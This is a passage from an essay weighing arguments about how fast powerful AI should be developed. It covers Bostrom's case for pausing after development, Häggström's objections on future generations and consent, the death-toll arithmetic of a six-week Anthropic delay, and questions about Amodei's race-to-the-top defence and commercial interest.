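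Bostrom adds that if safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, the best plan is often to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a pause that came too early might discredit later ones, and that a badly enforced one could move the work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. He is more favourable to a leading developer using part of its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when competitors catch up. Anthropic's six-week delay is close to this, except that it comes before the next model exists.

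In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, whom many living people care about. Including them could reverse Bostrom's result. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction, since so many people might live in the future. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

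In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he doesn't endorse the paper's perspective as the whole truth, but sees it as one voice in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views each get some weight. That is a reasonable way to study a hard problem, but it means his waiting times shouldn't be read as advice.

### Lost or postponed

A cure that arrives in 2037 instead of 2036 still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, but it comes too late for people who die in the year between, as a cure did for Amodei's father. Delaying AI likewise postpones most of its benefits for humanity as a whole, but some people die before they can receive them.

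About 170,000 people die each day, or about seven million in six weeks. That is the most deaths a six-week delay by Anthropic could cause, because the figure assumes that AI would eventually prevent every death and that the whole industry would wait too. Seven million people are about 0.09% of the world's population, so a delay that lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.09 percentage points would, on average, save more living people than it lost, even without counting future generations.

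The actual effect is probably smaller on both sides, since other companies did not stop. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Medical research also continues during a slowdown, because scientists can keep using existing models and hospitals can keep running trials.

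### Harms may come first

In 2026 Jones pointed out that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its harms sooner. A new drug reaches patients only if every step works, while an attacker needs to break only one link. AI that is superhuman at programming but mediocre at biology could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even though it could not cure cancer.

This changes the trade-off, because in Jones's earlier model the benefits start as soon as the danger has passed. If drugs still took seven or eight years to pass trials and approval, people could be exposed to the harms of powerful AI for most of a decade before they received many of its cures. Amodei could answer that the delay is a reason to start early, since the slow steps have to begin at some point. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly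 or misuse. But governments can speed up trials and companies can fix their software before powerful AI arrives, which would shorten the dangerous period.

### A narrower kind of AI

AlphaFold predicts protein shapes but cannot carry out cyberattacks. If tools like it could deliver most of the medical gains, the benefits would not justify building anything more dangerous. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes building powerful tools while avoiding systems that combine high intelligence with broad generality and autonomy.

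Amodei replies that biology will speed up tenfold only if AI takes over the whole research process. The weak-link formula supports this. With an elasticity of 1/2, even tools that did 60% of research tasks perfectly would make research only 2.5 times as productive, so 50 years of progress would take 20. That pace would be a historic achievement, but it is far slower than Amodei forecasts.

An AI becomes less narrow as it takes over more of the process. A virtual biologist that orders materials and plans weeks of experiments is already fairly autonomous, and its knowledge could help someone make a biological weapon. But it would not need to be good at hacking, persuasion or building better AI, and leaving out those skills might remove much of the danger. Nobody has shown how far developers can separate those skills from skill in biology, because leading companies build general models and then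 try to block the harmful uses.

Narrow tools could also make waiting for powerful AI less harmful. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%. Humanity could then wait 50 years for safer superintelligence with fewer deaths than now occur in ten. He thinks such a breakthrough is unlikely soon, partly because clinical trials take time.

### Whether inevitability excuses taking part

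Amodei's first two steps are hard to reconcile. If other companies would build powerful AI anyway, they would also deliver most of the cures, so Anthropic can't count the cures as a reason for its own work. It can claim credit only for making the outcome safer or bringing the benefits sooner. If the technology is not inevitable, the benefits count, but stopping must also be considered as an option.

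Every developer can also say that the others will go on without it. Each may be right, but by continuing they jointly create the race that each describes as beyond its control. In September 2026 a commentary on Amodei's essay quoted Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without achieving much else. Agreements are meant to solve this kind of problem, and Amodei now proposes one. In calling for governments to limit the pace of the whole industry, he assumes that people can control the speed of AI development, even if they can't stop it.

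Amodei's best defence is the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and other companies copy it to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's presence also makes competitors race towards superintelligence, and that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that the method still works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully. His recruitment evidence is only about the spread of safety practices, and the net effect on risk could be good or bad.

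### Consent

Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, just as a surgeon needs the patient's consent however good the odds of success. He doesn't propose requiring everyone's consent, which would amount to a ban.

Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch of powerful AI and less to lose. Under Jones's formula with γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept about twice the risk in return for unlimited income, 29% instead of 14%. A healthy, wealthy executive who chose a cautious policy would also be making that choice for people with more to gain from an early launch.

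The best reply to Häggström is that refusing to build AI also affects people who have not consented, including patients who would die without its cures. However, most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Amodei agrees that society must have a say and presents his slowdown as a way to make time for public debate. But his main proposal is American legislation, and Congress represents about 4% of the people who would bear the risk.

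### Amodei's commercial interest

Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and in the autumn of 2026 it was preparing to offer its shares to the public. His financial interest doesn't make his argument unsound, but the argument depends on his judgement that careful developers can make the risks "very small", and outsiders can't easily check that judgement. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition influence Amodei more than money does.

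Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and in January 2026 he wrote that all its founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it does not. A pledge to give away money also can't remove an interest in influence or reputation.

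Outside evaluators are a better safeguard because Anthropic now lets them examine its models and safety practices directly. Amodei has promised to stop if safe AI proves impossible, but Anthropic would still decide when that point had come, and he has not said what evidence would persuade him.
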